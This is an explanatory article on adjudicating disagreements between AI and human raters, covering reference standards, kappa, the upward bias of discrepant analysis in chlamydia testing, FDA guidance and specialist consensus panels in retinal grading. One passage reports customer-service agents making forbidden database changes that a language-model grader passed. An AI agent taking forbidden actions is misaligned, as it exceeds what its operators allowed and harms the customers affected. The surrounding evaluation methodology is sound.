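# Adjudicating disagreements between AI raters and human raters with better-informed reviewers

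## What adjudication is and why agreement with humans is not enough

Adjudication means sending a case to a better-informed reviewer or panel, called the adjudicator, who rules on it after other raters have labelled it. Researchers who compare AI systems with people use it because many models now make judgements, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture or whether a document is relevant to a lawsuit. An AI rater is a model that labels, grades or judges cases that people also judge.

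Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, describe a typical dispute from a Taipei emergency department. A detection program, whose output clinicians could not see, marked a fracture on a patient's left fifth rib. The radiologist's report listed no fracture, and the emergency physician had not noticed one either. A CT scan, which builds a three-dimensional picture from X-rays taken at many angles, showed a fine crack in that rib. On another patient's film, the program also marked a fracture that the report did not list, but a CT scan showed that it had mistaken a bra clasp for a break. Before the scans, the two cases looked the same because in both the program had marked a fracture and the radiologist had not.

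The hospital's full results for three months, with the program set against the reports, were these:

| | Report: fracture | Report: no fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Program: fracture | 431 | 1,357 |
| Program: no fracture | 148 | 18,972 |

The program and the report agree on 92.8% of the 20,908 cases. The cracked rib and the bra clasp are both among the 1,357 cases in the top right, and each lowers the agreement rate by the same amount. The rate would be 92.8% whether all 1,357 were real fractures or none were. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), a comparison of automatic graders for customer-service agents, makes the general point that disagreement statistics "cannot say which verdict is correct". A grader's consistency doesn't show that it is correct either. One of Im's graders, a language model that read each conversation and passed or failed it, repeated its verdict 98.2%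 of the time but matched the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations.

### Measuring raters against a standard

To measure accuracy rather than agreement, researchers need a reference standard, a set of labels that they treat as the truth. Huang and colleagues used the radiologists' reports. Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that a rater finds, here 431 of the 579 reported fractures, or 74%. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that it clears, here 18,972 of 20,329, or 93%. Mistakes in the reports affect both figures, so the program's correct detection of the cracked rib counted as a false positive. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for makers of medical tests, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), recommends the names "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" when the comparison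 is with something weaker than a reference standard. The arithmetic is the same, but these names don't imply that the comparison labels are correct.

Raw agreement is also high whenever one answer is much more common than the other. In *Artificial intelligence and pelvic fracture diagnosis on X-rays*, Rosa, Buccicardi and colleagues (2023) compared a program with radiologists on 235 suspected fracture sites. The two gave the same answer on 210 of them, or 89.4%. But the radiologists marked 45 sites as fractures and the program marked 40, and two raters who assigned that many positives at random would still agree about 70% of the time. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.894 − 0.703) / (1 − 0.703) = 0.64. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for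 chance on the same scale and works better when different cases have different raters, but neither statistic measures who is right.

### Why human labels cap the score

If radiologists mislabel 5 of every 100 films, a program that reads every film correctly agrees with them 95% of the time, while a program that copies all their labels, including the mistakes, agrees 100% of the time.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the general formula for the case where people mark a model's answers right or wrong. Let θ be the model's true accuracy, s the share of correct answers that the checkers accept, and f the share of wrong answers that they accept by mistake. The measured score is then

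r = sθ + f(1 − θ).

For a perfect model, θ is 1 and the score is s. If checkers accept 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, a perfect model scores 95%, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 86.5%, and one that is right half the time scores 52.5%, which is 2.5 points above its true accuracy. Label errors therefore raise the scores of weak models and lower those of strong ones. Anyone who knows s and f can solve the equation for θ, but finding them requires checking the checkers' own judgments.

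The cap does little harm until a model's score gets close to it. *TamilEOT* (2026), which introduces a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, estimates from 197 clips that 97.1% of its test labels are right. A score much above that would mean the model was reproducing the labellers' errors. The best model reached 86.1%, so label quality was not yet limiting its score.

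*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves that a model's score against human labels understates its accuracy if, when the human label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true label than that same wrong one. For a yes/no question, this means the model is right more than half the time when the human is wrong. Even a good model may not meet this condition. The paper also shows that the average accuracy of a large pool of annotators cannot exceed the square root of their average pairwise agreement, provided that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. This follows because two annotators agree whenever both are right. Annotators who agree on 81% of cases are therefore right on at most 90% on average. If both conditions hold, a model that matches their combined labels 92% of the time is more accurate than the average annotator,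 and showing this requires no adjudication.

This all depends on the condition about wrong labels, which a model trained on human labels may well break. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) gives an example from dentistry. Apical periodontitis is inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, and a single ordinary dental X-ray reveals only about 27% of the cases that a microscope finds in the tissue. If a hypothetical model scored 90% sensitivity against dentists' readings of these X-rays by reproducing what the dentists see, its sensitivity to the disease itself would be about 26%. A score against human labels can therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether the model shares the humans' mistakes.

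### The four states of a case

A case on which the AI and the human raters gave different labels is a disagreement case. If they gave the same label, right or wrong, it is an agreement case. Crossing this with the truth gives four states:

| State | Kind of case | If adjudicators see only disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Agreement | Stays unexamined |
| Only the AI right | Disagreement | Comes to light |
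| Only the human right | Disagreement | Comes to light |
| Both wrong | Agreement | Stays hidden |

When the AI and human raters agree on a wrong label, the case is a joint error. If they disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. With more than two possible labels, they can disagree and both be wrong, and an adjudicator can catch this only if allowed to choose a label that neither rater gave.

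Errors shared by the AI and human raters could easily outnumber the errors that a disagreement exposes. In the Taipei data, if 1% of the 18,972 cases that were negative in both the program's output and the report had a fracture, both would have missed about 190 fractures, more than the 148 that the program alone missed. That is a modest assumption, since Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which radiologists' sensitivity for rib fractures on chest films was as low as 15%.

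### Ways of being better informed

An adjudicator's only advantage may be more time, which is enough to catch mistakes where the first rater overlooked an obvious answer. In the TamilEOT project, one listener disagreed with all seven labellers on three of the 197 clips, and a second listen showed that the labellers were right.

Medicine usually relies on expertise to resolve disagreements between raters. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, the protocol for a trial of fracture detection, assigns 500 X-rays to two specialists, each with more than ten years' experience. A more senior colleague decides the cases where they disagree.

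Other studies give the adjudicators more evidence. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, two orthopaedic surgeons had the first X-rays, CT scans where they existed, and images from two to four weeks later. They counted a child as free of fracture only if the first images were normal and the later ones revealed nothing.

Discussion with peers is another route. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021), two separate panels of three radiologists read the same 1,100 chest X-rays, then discussed their differences in anonymous written rounds. On fractures, agreement (alpha) was 0.51 between single readers and 0.74 between the two panels after discussion. One reader who had spotted a faint break could usually persuade the other two. But the researchers had no CT scans, so they could measure only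 whether the panels agreed with each other, and on one film with a possible collapsed lung the panels reached opposite answers after discussion.

Finally, a tool can sometimes check the answer itself. Im's customer-service agents could change a database of bookings and orders, and a short program checked whether the task called for a change and whether one had occurred. Human annotators found 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The program caught all 11, while the language-model grader passed every one. But because the program checked only whether a change occurred, it also passed cases where a change was due and the agent made the wrong one.

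Some of these routes, such as more time, expertise and discussion, produce a better opinion because the adjudicators look harder at the evidence the first raters had. Others, such as a scan, a tissue sample or a database record, establish the facts better by adding outside information. This difference is easy to miss in published accuracy figures. Alkhattab and Bokhary found that 34 of 44 AI studies of apical periodontitis had scored the model against someone's reading of the same image, or against a reference that could not be identified. They also found that one commercial system had a sensitivity of 92.3% when scored against two readers of the same X-rays, but 47.9% in another study that used blinded readings of 3D scans. The two studies also differed in size and patients, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the reference standard. The 3D scans are imperfect too, finding about 89%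 of what the microscope finds.

### The main design choices

Researchers must first decide which cases to send to the better-informed reviewers. Sending only the disagreements means the fewest cases to review, but it invites discrepant analysis, in which researchers re-check those cases and then recalculate accuracy as if the raters were right whenever they agreed. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review by Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), notes that methodologists generally advise against this because its estimates are biased. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports re-testing 86 discordant results with a third assay but reclassifying none of them, for much the same reason.

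The FDA suggests checking all the disagreements plus a random sample of the agreements. The agreements serve as control cases. They can reveal errors that the AI and human raters share, and they mean adjudicators cannot assume that every case is disputed. The sampling has to be random, or at least follow a known rule. Of the 1,357 fractures that only the program reported, Huang and colleagues sent 11 to CT review, picking cases that already had a scan and seemed clinically relevant, and 7 proved real. Eleven hand-picked cases cannot show how many of the 1,357 were real. Applying the same share to all of them would give more than 860 fractures missed by the radiologists, who reported 579, but Huang and colleagues do not claim that figure.

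Researchers must also decide what the adjudicators see. Blinding means hiding from them which label came from the AI and which from a person, and some studies hide the labels altogether. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which an answer that reviewers have already seen influences their own judgement. The surgeons in the hip study saw no AI output. The reviewers in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a study of blood clots in the lung, saw both the radiology report and the AI's output. The AI can also bias the result more directly if its own answer counts towards the reference standard. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary on a study of animal X-rays, objects that the study treated the middle opinion of a group that included the AI as the truth, so the AI was partly judged against its own output. Blinding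 does not fix this, so researchers have to leave the AI's output out of the reference standard. Neither step helps when the image does not show a lesion, because both the AI and the adjudicators will miss it.

Adjudicators also need a rule for settling their own disagreements, and majority vote suits some questions but not others. For fractures, Duggan and colleagues' two panels agreed more when any one reader's "present" was enough (alpha 0.75) than under majority vote (0.64), because the usual error was overlooking a faint break. For cloudy patches in the lung, the panels agreed more under majority vote (0.62) than under the one-reader rule (0.43), because readers saw the same patch but disagreed about what to call it.

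The last question is whether an adjudicator may answer "cannot be decided". Some cases are so ambiguous that competent, fully informed reviewers still differ and no single label is the truth. Forcing an answer on such a case penalises whichever rater landed on the other side. The radiologists in *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, a study of neck fractures on CT, could therefore mark a scan "indeterminate". However, people use this option unevenly. One of Duggan and colleagues' panels chose "hedge" for possible lung nodules more readily than the other, and since the researchers counted a hedge as a finding, agreement on nodules fell from 0.37 to 0.33 after discussion. Im left no label open. Two annotators judging whether the agent had complied with company policy reached a kappa of only 0.31, even after a meeting to align their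 criteria, yet a further meeting settled every conversation as a yes or a no, with written reasons. Im then repeated the analysis on only the labels that the annotators had agreed on independently. The main results held, but the ranking of the graders on policy compliance changed, and Im makes no claim about that ranking.

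## Chlamydia tests: the bias in re-checking only the disagreements

Discrepant analysis developed in infection testing, where microbiologists and statisticians were arguing about it long before anyone compared language models with people. *Chlamydia trachomatis*, the most common sexually transmitted bacterium, can cause pelvic inflammatory disease in women, which can lead to infertility and pregnancies outside the womb. Laboratories used to diagnose infections by culture, which means growing the bacterium in living cells. A positive culture is nearly always right, but culture misses some infections.

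By the 1990s manufacturers were selling tests that detect parts of the bacterium instead. Some detect its proteins, while others, such as the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), copy a stretch of its DNA until there is enough to detect. These tests were often positive when culture was negative. With culture as the reference standard, every such result counted as a false positive, though many came from infections that culture had missed.

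Laboratories responded by running a third test, the "resolver", only on the disputed samples. Where the third test agreed with the new one, they changed the culture result to match, then recalculated the new test's sensitivity and specificity. Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, trace the practice back to at least 1984 and list studies that used it for gonorrhoea, tuberculosis, hepatitis C, herpes and several other infections. Published criticism began only in 1996.

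### One set of 324 samples, scored three ways

Alonzo and Pepe work through data that Wu and colleagues published in 1991, from 324 men and women at two clinics in China and Taiwan. The test under evaluation was an enzyme immunoassay (EIA), which detects the bacterium's proteins, and PCR was the third test.

| | Culture positive | Culture negative |
|---|---|---|
| EIA positive | 20 | 7 |
| EIA negative | 3 | 294 |

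Measured against culture, the EIA had a sensitivity of 20 out of 23 (87.0%) and a specificity of 294 out of 301 (97.7%). PCR then resolved the ten disagreements, finding infection in four of the seven samples positive only by EIA and no infection in one of the three positive only by culture. Changing those five culture results raised sensitivity to 24 out of 26 (92.3%) and specificity to 99.0%.

But Wu and colleagues had also run PCR on the other samples, so Alonzo and Pepe could check the 294 that were negative on both tests. Two were positive by PCR. Alonzo and Pepe then scored the EIA against what they call a composite reference standard, which counts a person as infected if either culture or PCR is positive, whatever the EIA result. Sensitivity came out at 24 out of 29, or 82.8%, lower than the figure that discrepant analysis was meant to correct. The two shared misses account for only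 part of the drop from 92.3%. The composite standard also restores the culture-positive sample that discrepant analysis had reclassified as negative because of its PCR result. Leaving that sample as negative gives 24 out of 28, or 85.7%.

Two samples out of 294 changed the result this much because there were so few infections. If PCR had found nine infections among the 294, about 3%, sensitivity under the composite rule would have been 66.7%. Specificity would have dropped only from 99% to 98% even if half of the 294 had been infected.

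### Why the score can only go up

Suppose an AI and a group of human raters each answer yes or no on 1,000 items. They agree on 800 and differ on 200, so the AI scores 80% against the human labels. Adjudicators review the 200 disagreements and side with the AI on 130. Discrepant analysis changes the human label on those 130 and leaves the rest alone, which gives the AI 930 matches, or 93%.

Now suppose the adjudicators had tossed a coin for each disagreement. They would have backed the AI on about 100 of the 200, and its score would have risen to about 90% on no evidence. The score can't fall, because a ruling for the AI turns a mismatch into a match, a ruling for the humans leaves the mismatch in place, and nobody re-checks the matches. The FDA notes in its guidance that flipping a coin instead of running a third laboratory test would also raise the apparent agreement.

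A better third test does not remove this bias. Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, objected that the estimates stay too high even when a perfect test settles the disputes, and concluded that laboratories should not use the method to evaluate tests. Miller reached the same result with algebra and worked numbers, as did Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*. The bias comes from samples that both the new test and culture get wrong. If both miss an infection, the sample never reaches the third test, and the recalculation counts the infected person as healthy and correctly cleared by the new test.

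Alonzo and Pepe also object that the method doesn't clearly define "infected", because the definition depends on the test being judged. Six people in the Taiwan and China data had a negative culture and a positive PCR. Discrepant analysis counted the four with a positive EIA as infected and the two with a negative EIA as uninfected, though all six had the same results on the other two tests.

### The defence

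Supporters of discrepant analysis could reply that culture also makes mistakes, and that leaving them uncorrected is a bias too. *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) compared the two biases for a DNA-based chlamydia test. The results support this reply for specificity, where the bias after re-checking was small and generally less than the bias from using culture alone. For sensitivity, the comparison depends critically on whether culture's specificity is exactly 100% or slightly less.

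A made-up example shows why such a small difference matters. Of 1,000 people, 50 are infected. The new test detects 45 of them, with no false positives, and culture detects 40. Thirty-six of the infected people test positive on both, so 4 are positive only by culture, 9 only on the new test, and 1 on neither. In the version that Green and colleagues describe, laboratories re-test only the samples that are positive on the new test and negative by culture, which in this example are those 9.

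| Sensitivity of the new test | Culture gives no false alarms | Culture gives 5 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Measured against culture | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| After re-testing the 9 | 91.8% | 83.3% |

If culture never gives a false alarm, the uncorrected figure is exactly right and re-testing makes it less accurate. If culture gives just five false alarms among 950 healthy people, a specificity of 99.5%, the uncorrected figure is ten points too low, and re-testing brings it closer to the truth. If the laboratory had also re-tested the samples that only culture marked positive, it would have removed the false alarms and got 91.8% again.

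Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) explain in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that errors in the reference test can raise or lower the new test's apparent sensitivity, or cancel out, depending on how they fall across the four cells of the table. Re-checking only the disagreements always raises the estimate or leaves it unchanged. The corrected figure is therefore sometimes closer to the true sensitivity than the uncorrected one and sometimes not, and nobody can tell which from the disagreements alone. The uncorrected figure can be very far off. Hawkins and colleagues cite a hypothetical case by Valenstein in which a test with a true sensitivity of 98% appears to have a sensitivity of 67.1%.

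This is a fair defence against the claim that discrepant analysis always makes things worse, but it isn't a reason to trust the result, because a researcher who doesn't know the number of joint errors doesn't know the size of either bias.

### What the regulator advised, and what laboratories did

In its guidance, the FDA calls discrepant analysis "just a more complicated wrong solution". Its worked example has 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. The new test and an imperfect comparison test agree on 211 people, but both are wrong on 7 of those. They disagree on the other 9, and according to a reference standard, the new test is right on 8.

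Changing the table to fit those rulings raises overall agreement from 95.9% to 99.5% and gives the new test a sensitivity of 45 out of 46, or 97.8%. Its true sensitivity in the example is 44 out of 51, or 86.3%, so the uncorrected figure of 90.9% was closer. The FDA therefore advises test makers to leave the original table unchanged and report any re-test results next to it.

Practice has been mixed since then. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a 2023 study of a test for bacteria and yeast in joint fluid, ran extra tests on the disputed samples but did not use them to recalculate performance. *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, a 2010 study of one laboratory's own PCR test, settled the disputes with other methods and did recalculate. It reported that specificity rose from 88.6% to 93.6% and sensitivity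 from 93.6% to 94.5%. Both increases could be real, but re-checking only the disputed samples could not have lowered either figure, so the rise is no evidence for the test.

### What the disputes do settle

Re-checking only the disagreements is not useless, because the disputes alone fix the difference in accuracy between the two raters. In the example with 1,000 items, call the number of joint errors J. Both raters are right on the other 800 − J agreement cases. If the adjudicators' rulings are correct, the AI is also right on 130 disputes and the humans on 70, so

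AI accuracy = (800 − J + 130) / 1,000

human accuracy = (800 − J + 70) / 1,000

difference = (130 − 70) / 1,000 = 6 points.

Each joint error lowers both raters' accuracy by the same amount, so J affects the accuracies but not the difference between them. With no joint errors, the AI's accuracy is 93% and the humans' is 87%, while with 80 joint errors they are 85% and 79%. The 93% from discrepant analysis is the highest accuracy the AI could have, and it is correct only if the AI and the humans never made the same mistake.

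The 6-point gap is also subject to sampling error. If the 1,000 items are a random sample of a larger set, the standard error of the gap is the square root of (0.2 − 0.06²) / 1,000, or 1.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 3.3 to 8.7 points.

This seems to contradict FDA guidance, which states that re-checking the disputes can show which test is right more often but not how much more. In the guidance's own example, the new test is right on 212 people and the comparison test on 205, and the disputes alone give that gap of 7 (8 − 1). The FDA's warning is about the relative size of the difference and whether it carries over to other people, and it holds for both. In the 1,000 items, if J is 0, the AI makes 70 errors to the humans' 130, roughly half as many. If J is 80, it makes 150 to their 210, a cut of less than a third.

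The gap in accuracy also changes with the population. The FDA repeats its example with four times as many healthy people, keeping the error rates among the sick and among the healthy unchanged. The new test is then right in 17 disagreements and wrong in 1 among 727 people, so its lead in accuracy shrinks from 3.2 percentage points to 2.2.

Sensitivity and specificity are harder to pin down, because each has its own denominator. Suppose the 1,000 answers split up like this:

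| | Humans: yes | Humans: no |
|---|---|---|
| AI: yes | 170 | 120, of which 90 are truly yes |
| AI: no | 80, of which 40 are truly yes | 630 |

The reviewers side with the AI in 90 of the disputes in the top right and 40 of those in the bottom left, 130 in all. The AI finds 90 true positives that the humans miss, and the humans find 40 that the AI misses, a difference of 50. The difference in sensitivity is 50 divided by the number of true positives among all 1,000 items, some of which are items on which the AI and the humans agree.

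| AI / humans | No joint errors | 80 shared misses | 80 shared false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% / 87% | 85% / 79% | 85% / 79% |
| Sensitivity | 86.7% / 70.0% | 68.4% / 55.3% | 81.8% / 59.1% |
| Sensitivity gap | 16.7 points | 13.2 points | 22.7 points |
| Specificity | 95.7% / 94.3% | 95.2% / 93.5% | 85.9% / 84.6% |
| Specificity gap | 1.4 points | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |

The disagreements show that the AI is ahead on both measures. But its lead in sensitivity ranges from 13 to 23 points across these three cases, and the sensitivity itself varies by 18 points.

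Checking only part of the agreements helps with some questions. If adjudicators also review the 170 items that both raters marked yes, they know every true positive that either rater found. They can then calculate that the AI's sensitivity is 1.24 times the humans' (260/210), however many cases both missed. They also know what share of the AI's "yes" answers are correct. Alonzo and Pepe found something similar for chlamydia. For the EIA, discrepant analysis and their composite standard gave the same share of positives that were real, 24 out of 27, and nearly the same specificity. They conclude that a study interested only in those two figures could re-test just the disputes, but that is not enough to estimate sensitivity.

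### When the adjudicators are wrong

So far the adjudicators have made no mistakes. Let s be the share of disputes on which the AI is truly right. Adjudicators rule correctly with probability a when the AI is right, and with probability h when the human is right. They side with the AI when they correctly back it and also when they wrongly overrule a human who was right, so the share of disputes that the AI appears to win is

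s·a + (1 − s)(1 − h).

If the adjudicators are equally accurate whether the AI or the human is right, their mistakes shrink the AI's lead without reversing it. With s = 0.65, the true share in the example, and a = h = 0.8, the AI appears to win 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59 of the disputes, or 118 out of 200, and its lead in accuracy appears to be 3.6 points instead of 6. In general, when a = h, the distance from an even split is multiplied by 2a − 1, here 0.6, so adjudicators who do better than chance still pick the right winner on average.

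Adjudicators can make the wrong side look more accurate if they err more often when the AI is right than when the human is. Adjudicators who trained like the human raters and look at the same evidence may share their blind spots. They would then nearly always recognize when the human is right, but often repeat the human's mistake when only the AI is right. If the AI is right in 65% of disputes, and adjudicators side with it in 60% of those (a = 0.6) and with the human in 95% of the rest (h = 0.95), the AI appears to win about 41% of disputes (0.39 + 0.0175). With h at 0.95, the AI appears to lose most disputes whenever a is below about 0.74.

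Adjudicators who lean toward the AI make it look better than it is. Suppose the AI is right in only 40% of the disputes, but the adjudicators find its answers persuasive, so that a = 0.95 and h = 0.6. The AI then appears to win 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 of them. We can also use these values to work backwards from a result. If the adjudicators back the AI on 130 of 200 disputes, it was actually right on about 91, so the humans were the better raters.

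In the extreme case, the adjudicator simply repeats one of the two original raters. The FDA warns that repeating either of the original tests on the disputed samples gives no useful information about performance. In the 2010 chlamydia study, the laboratory's PCR test gave the same result every time on the disputed samples. A test that always gives the same result has a = 1 and h = 0, so the formula gives 1 for every value of s.

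Even if the third test isn't identical to either of the first two, it can resemble one of them. Alonzo and Pepe are particularly concerned about third tests whose errors are similar in kind to the new test's. *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system*, a 2023 study of a test for eight sexually transmitted infections, reports that the new test disagreed with the earlier results on 53 of 313 specimens. The researchers ran another PCR on 52 of them, and it agreed with the new test on 34 and the earlier result on 18, a ratio close to the example's 130 to 70.

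But the deciding PCR used the same DNA preparation as the new test. If too little bacterial DNA had come through the preparation, both would have missed the infection, and the PCR would have wrongly supported the new test's negative result. This would matter most in the 33 of the 52 disputes where the new test was negative and the earlier result positive. The PCR also agreed with the new test in most of the study's disputes, but with the earlier result in 10 of the 17 about chlamydia.

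The formula needs values for a and h, which can't be estimated from the disputed cases because nobody knows the right answers there. Researchers have to test their adjudicators on similar cases where the truth is known, or else work out how large a lean would overturn the result and judge whether a lean that large is plausible.

### Sampling the agreements

Joint errors are easier to deal with. Hawkins and colleagues credit Meier, an FDA statistician, with suggesting that laboratories also run the third test on a random sample of the cases where the first two tests agree. To estimate the number of positives in each of the table's four cells, they multiply the share of re-tested samples that were positive by the total number of samples in that cell, then add up the cells.

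Their invented example has 3,000 specimens. The laboratory takes 200 at random from each of the four cells, 800 in all, and runs a perfect third test on them.

| New test / reference test | Specimens | Positive among 200 re-tested | Estimated positives in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive / positive | 1,800 | 190 | 1,710 |
| Positive / negative | 600 | 80 | 240 |
| Negative / positive | 200 | 30 | 30 |
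| Negative / negative | 400 | 30 | 60 |

The new test caught an estimated 1,950 of 2,040 positives, a sensitivity of 95.6% (95% interval ±1.4 points). Against the reference test alone, it had scored 90%. Discrepant analysis of the same numbers would give 2,040 out of 2,070, or 98.6%, so in this example discrepant analysis is off by 3 points and the uncorrected figure by nearly 6. Defenders of discrepant analysis had this situation in mind, but we can tell that it holds only by re-checking a sample of the agreements.

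Sampling by cell also requires fewer runs of the third test. The laboratory needs 800 here, but would need about 1,450 to get the same precision by comparing the new test directly with the third one.

Suppose that adjudicators review a random 100 of the 800 agreement cases and find that the AI and the human raters were both wrong on 10. That implies about 80 joint errors, and accuracies of 85% for the AI and 79% for the human raters. With only 100 cases checked, the true rate of joint errors could easily be anywhere from 5.5% to 17.4%, which puts the AI's accuracy between about 79% and 89%. The 6-point gap doesn't depend on this sample.

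The number of agreements to check depends on the purpose of the study. In the Taiwan and China data, Alonzo and Pepe calculate that re-testing half of the shared negatives instead of all of them would increase the standard error of the sensitivity by only 15% and have almost no effect on the precision of the specificity. Researchers have since used the design to evaluate AI, for instance to compare an AI's urgent-care advice with doctors'.

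Hawkins and colleagues' method gives unbiased figures only when the third test is always right, and they say that no such test exists in most applications. Adjudicators' mistakes therefore affect the estimate. If adjudicators wrongly reject 5% of correct answers, they will report about 40 joint errors among 800 agreement cases even when there are none. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues judged in their review that research is still needed to establish whether the sampled versions of discrepant analysis remove the bias or only reduce it.

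### The same bias with language models

Researchers who use language models to sort documents face the same problem. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions* simulates it with 100 documents, 31 of them relevant. Each simulated person labels a document correctly 80% of the time. Two people label every document, and a third settles their disagreements to produce the human reference standard. Two simulated models then label the same documents, one with an 84% chance of being right on each document and the other with a 76% chance.

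The weaker model found 77% of the relevant documents, but appeared to find only 63% when scored against the human labels. When the simulation replaced the human label with the truth on every disputed document, the estimate rose to 79%. When a fourth fallible person settled the disputes instead, it was 80%. The institute concludes that scoring a model against human labels underestimates its performance and that correcting only the disagreements overestimates it.

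The better model also scored 63% against the human labels, and replacing the disputed labels with the true ones raised its score to 81%, the same as its true score. The institute's code then mistakenly reuses those labels in the step where a fourth person should have settled the disputes, so there is no result for that step. These figures come from a single run with 31 relevant documents, so one document changes a score by about three points. The method itself biases scores upward, but the run is too small to estimate by how much.

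The simulation probably understates that size, because its people and models make their mistakes independently. Three people who are each right 80% of the time, with the third breaking ties, produce a wrong label on about 10% of documents. The weaker model is wrong on 24%, so by chance the label and the model are both wrong on only about 2.5%. A model that had learned from such people's labels could repeat many more of their mistakes. If it repeated all of them, about 10% of documents would be joint errors, and re-checking the disagreements would find none of them.

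## Eye photographs and chest X-rays: specialists who discuss until they agree

Laboratories can settle a disputed chlamydia result by running another test on the sample. Researchers who evaluate AI on eye photographs or chest X-rays often have only the image, so they build the reference standard from specialists' readings of it. Deliberation is one way to combine those readings. Each specialist first grades the image alone. If the grades differ, the specialists see one another's grades and comments, look again and give a new grade, repeating this until they agree or reach a fixed limit. Unlike a majority vote on the first grades, discussion lets a reader who has spotted something point it out to others who missed it. But a senior or confident reader can talk the others out of a correct answer, so some studies hide the readers' names from each other.

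Many AI evaluations are much less thorough. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers AI products that read eye images. Of the 167 datasets used to measure their accuracy, 29 had labels from one grader, 43 from two and 41 from three or more. The studies didn't report the number of graders for the other 54. Some single-grader studies adjudicated only the images on which the AI and the grader disagreed, as the chlamydia laboratories did with their samples.

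### Three specialists, three ophthalmologists and an algorithm

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors grade this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, from photographs on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. The earliest visible sign is usually a microaneurysm, a bulge in a capillary wall that looks like a tiny red dot.

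Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, evaluated an algorithm on 1,813 gradable photographs from screening clinics. Three retina specialists graded every photograph alone, then met face to face to discuss each one they disagreed on until they agreed on a grade. They graded 210 photographs as moderate or worse, and their consensus grades became the reference standard. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs without discussion.

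| Detecting moderate or worse disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | Weighted kappa, all five grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single retina specialists | 74–82% | 99% | 0.80–0.91 |
| Specialists' majority before discussion | 88.1% | 99.4% | 0.91 |
| Single ophthalmologists | 75–76% | 98–99% | 0.80–0.84 |
| Ophthalmologists' majority | 83.8% | 98.1% | 0.87 |
| Algorithm | 97.1% | 92.3% | 0.84 |

The kappa in the last column is quadratically weighted, so the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of the number of steps between grades. Confusing "none" with "mild" is penalized one-sixteenth as much as confusing "none" with "proliferative".

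The specialists helped write the standard they were scored against, which should raise their scores. Even so, each missed between 18% and 26% of the moderate or worse cases when working alone. Their majority vote did better than any one of them because they often missed different cases, and the vote misses a case only if at least two readers miss it.

The algorithm missed 6 of the 210 cases, and the ophthalmologists' majority missed 34. But the algorithm also raised 123 false alarms to their 31, so it was wrong about twice as often overall. The researchers had set it to be very sensitive because screening is meant to catch nearly everyone who needs treatment. The area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on that setting, was 0.986. This is the probability that the algorithm gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Krause and colleagues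 conclude that the algorithm was about as good as an individual ophthalmologist or retina specialist.

The specialists discussed only the photographs on which they disagreed with each other, so the algorithm had no influence on the selection. Errors that all three made when grading alone stayed in the standard, but the selection did not bias the score in the algorithm's favour. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, an evaluation in Thailand's national screening programme, instead accepted the shared grade as correct when the algorithm and the local grader agreed on an image that no specialist had adjudicated. In the data from Krause and colleagues, this shortcut would have hidden at most 6 of the 210 cases, because the algorithm missed only 6. They knew this only because specialists had graded every photograph.

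### What the discussion corrected

Discussion changed the specialists' majority grade on 113 photographs, raising it on 97 and lowering it on 16. The largest group was 58 photographs that the majority had graded as healthy and the consensus graded as mild. These were nearly half of the 125 mild cases.

One retina specialist then went through the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus and gave each a likely reason. The direction of the errors differs from one reason to the next:

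| Likely reason | Photographs | Consensus grade higher | Consensus grade lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 69 | 63 | 6 |
| Artefact or real lesion | 39 | 6 | 33 |
| Haemorrhage or microaneurysm | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| Extent of the lesions | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Haemorrhage or not | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| Other | 10 | 5 | 5 |

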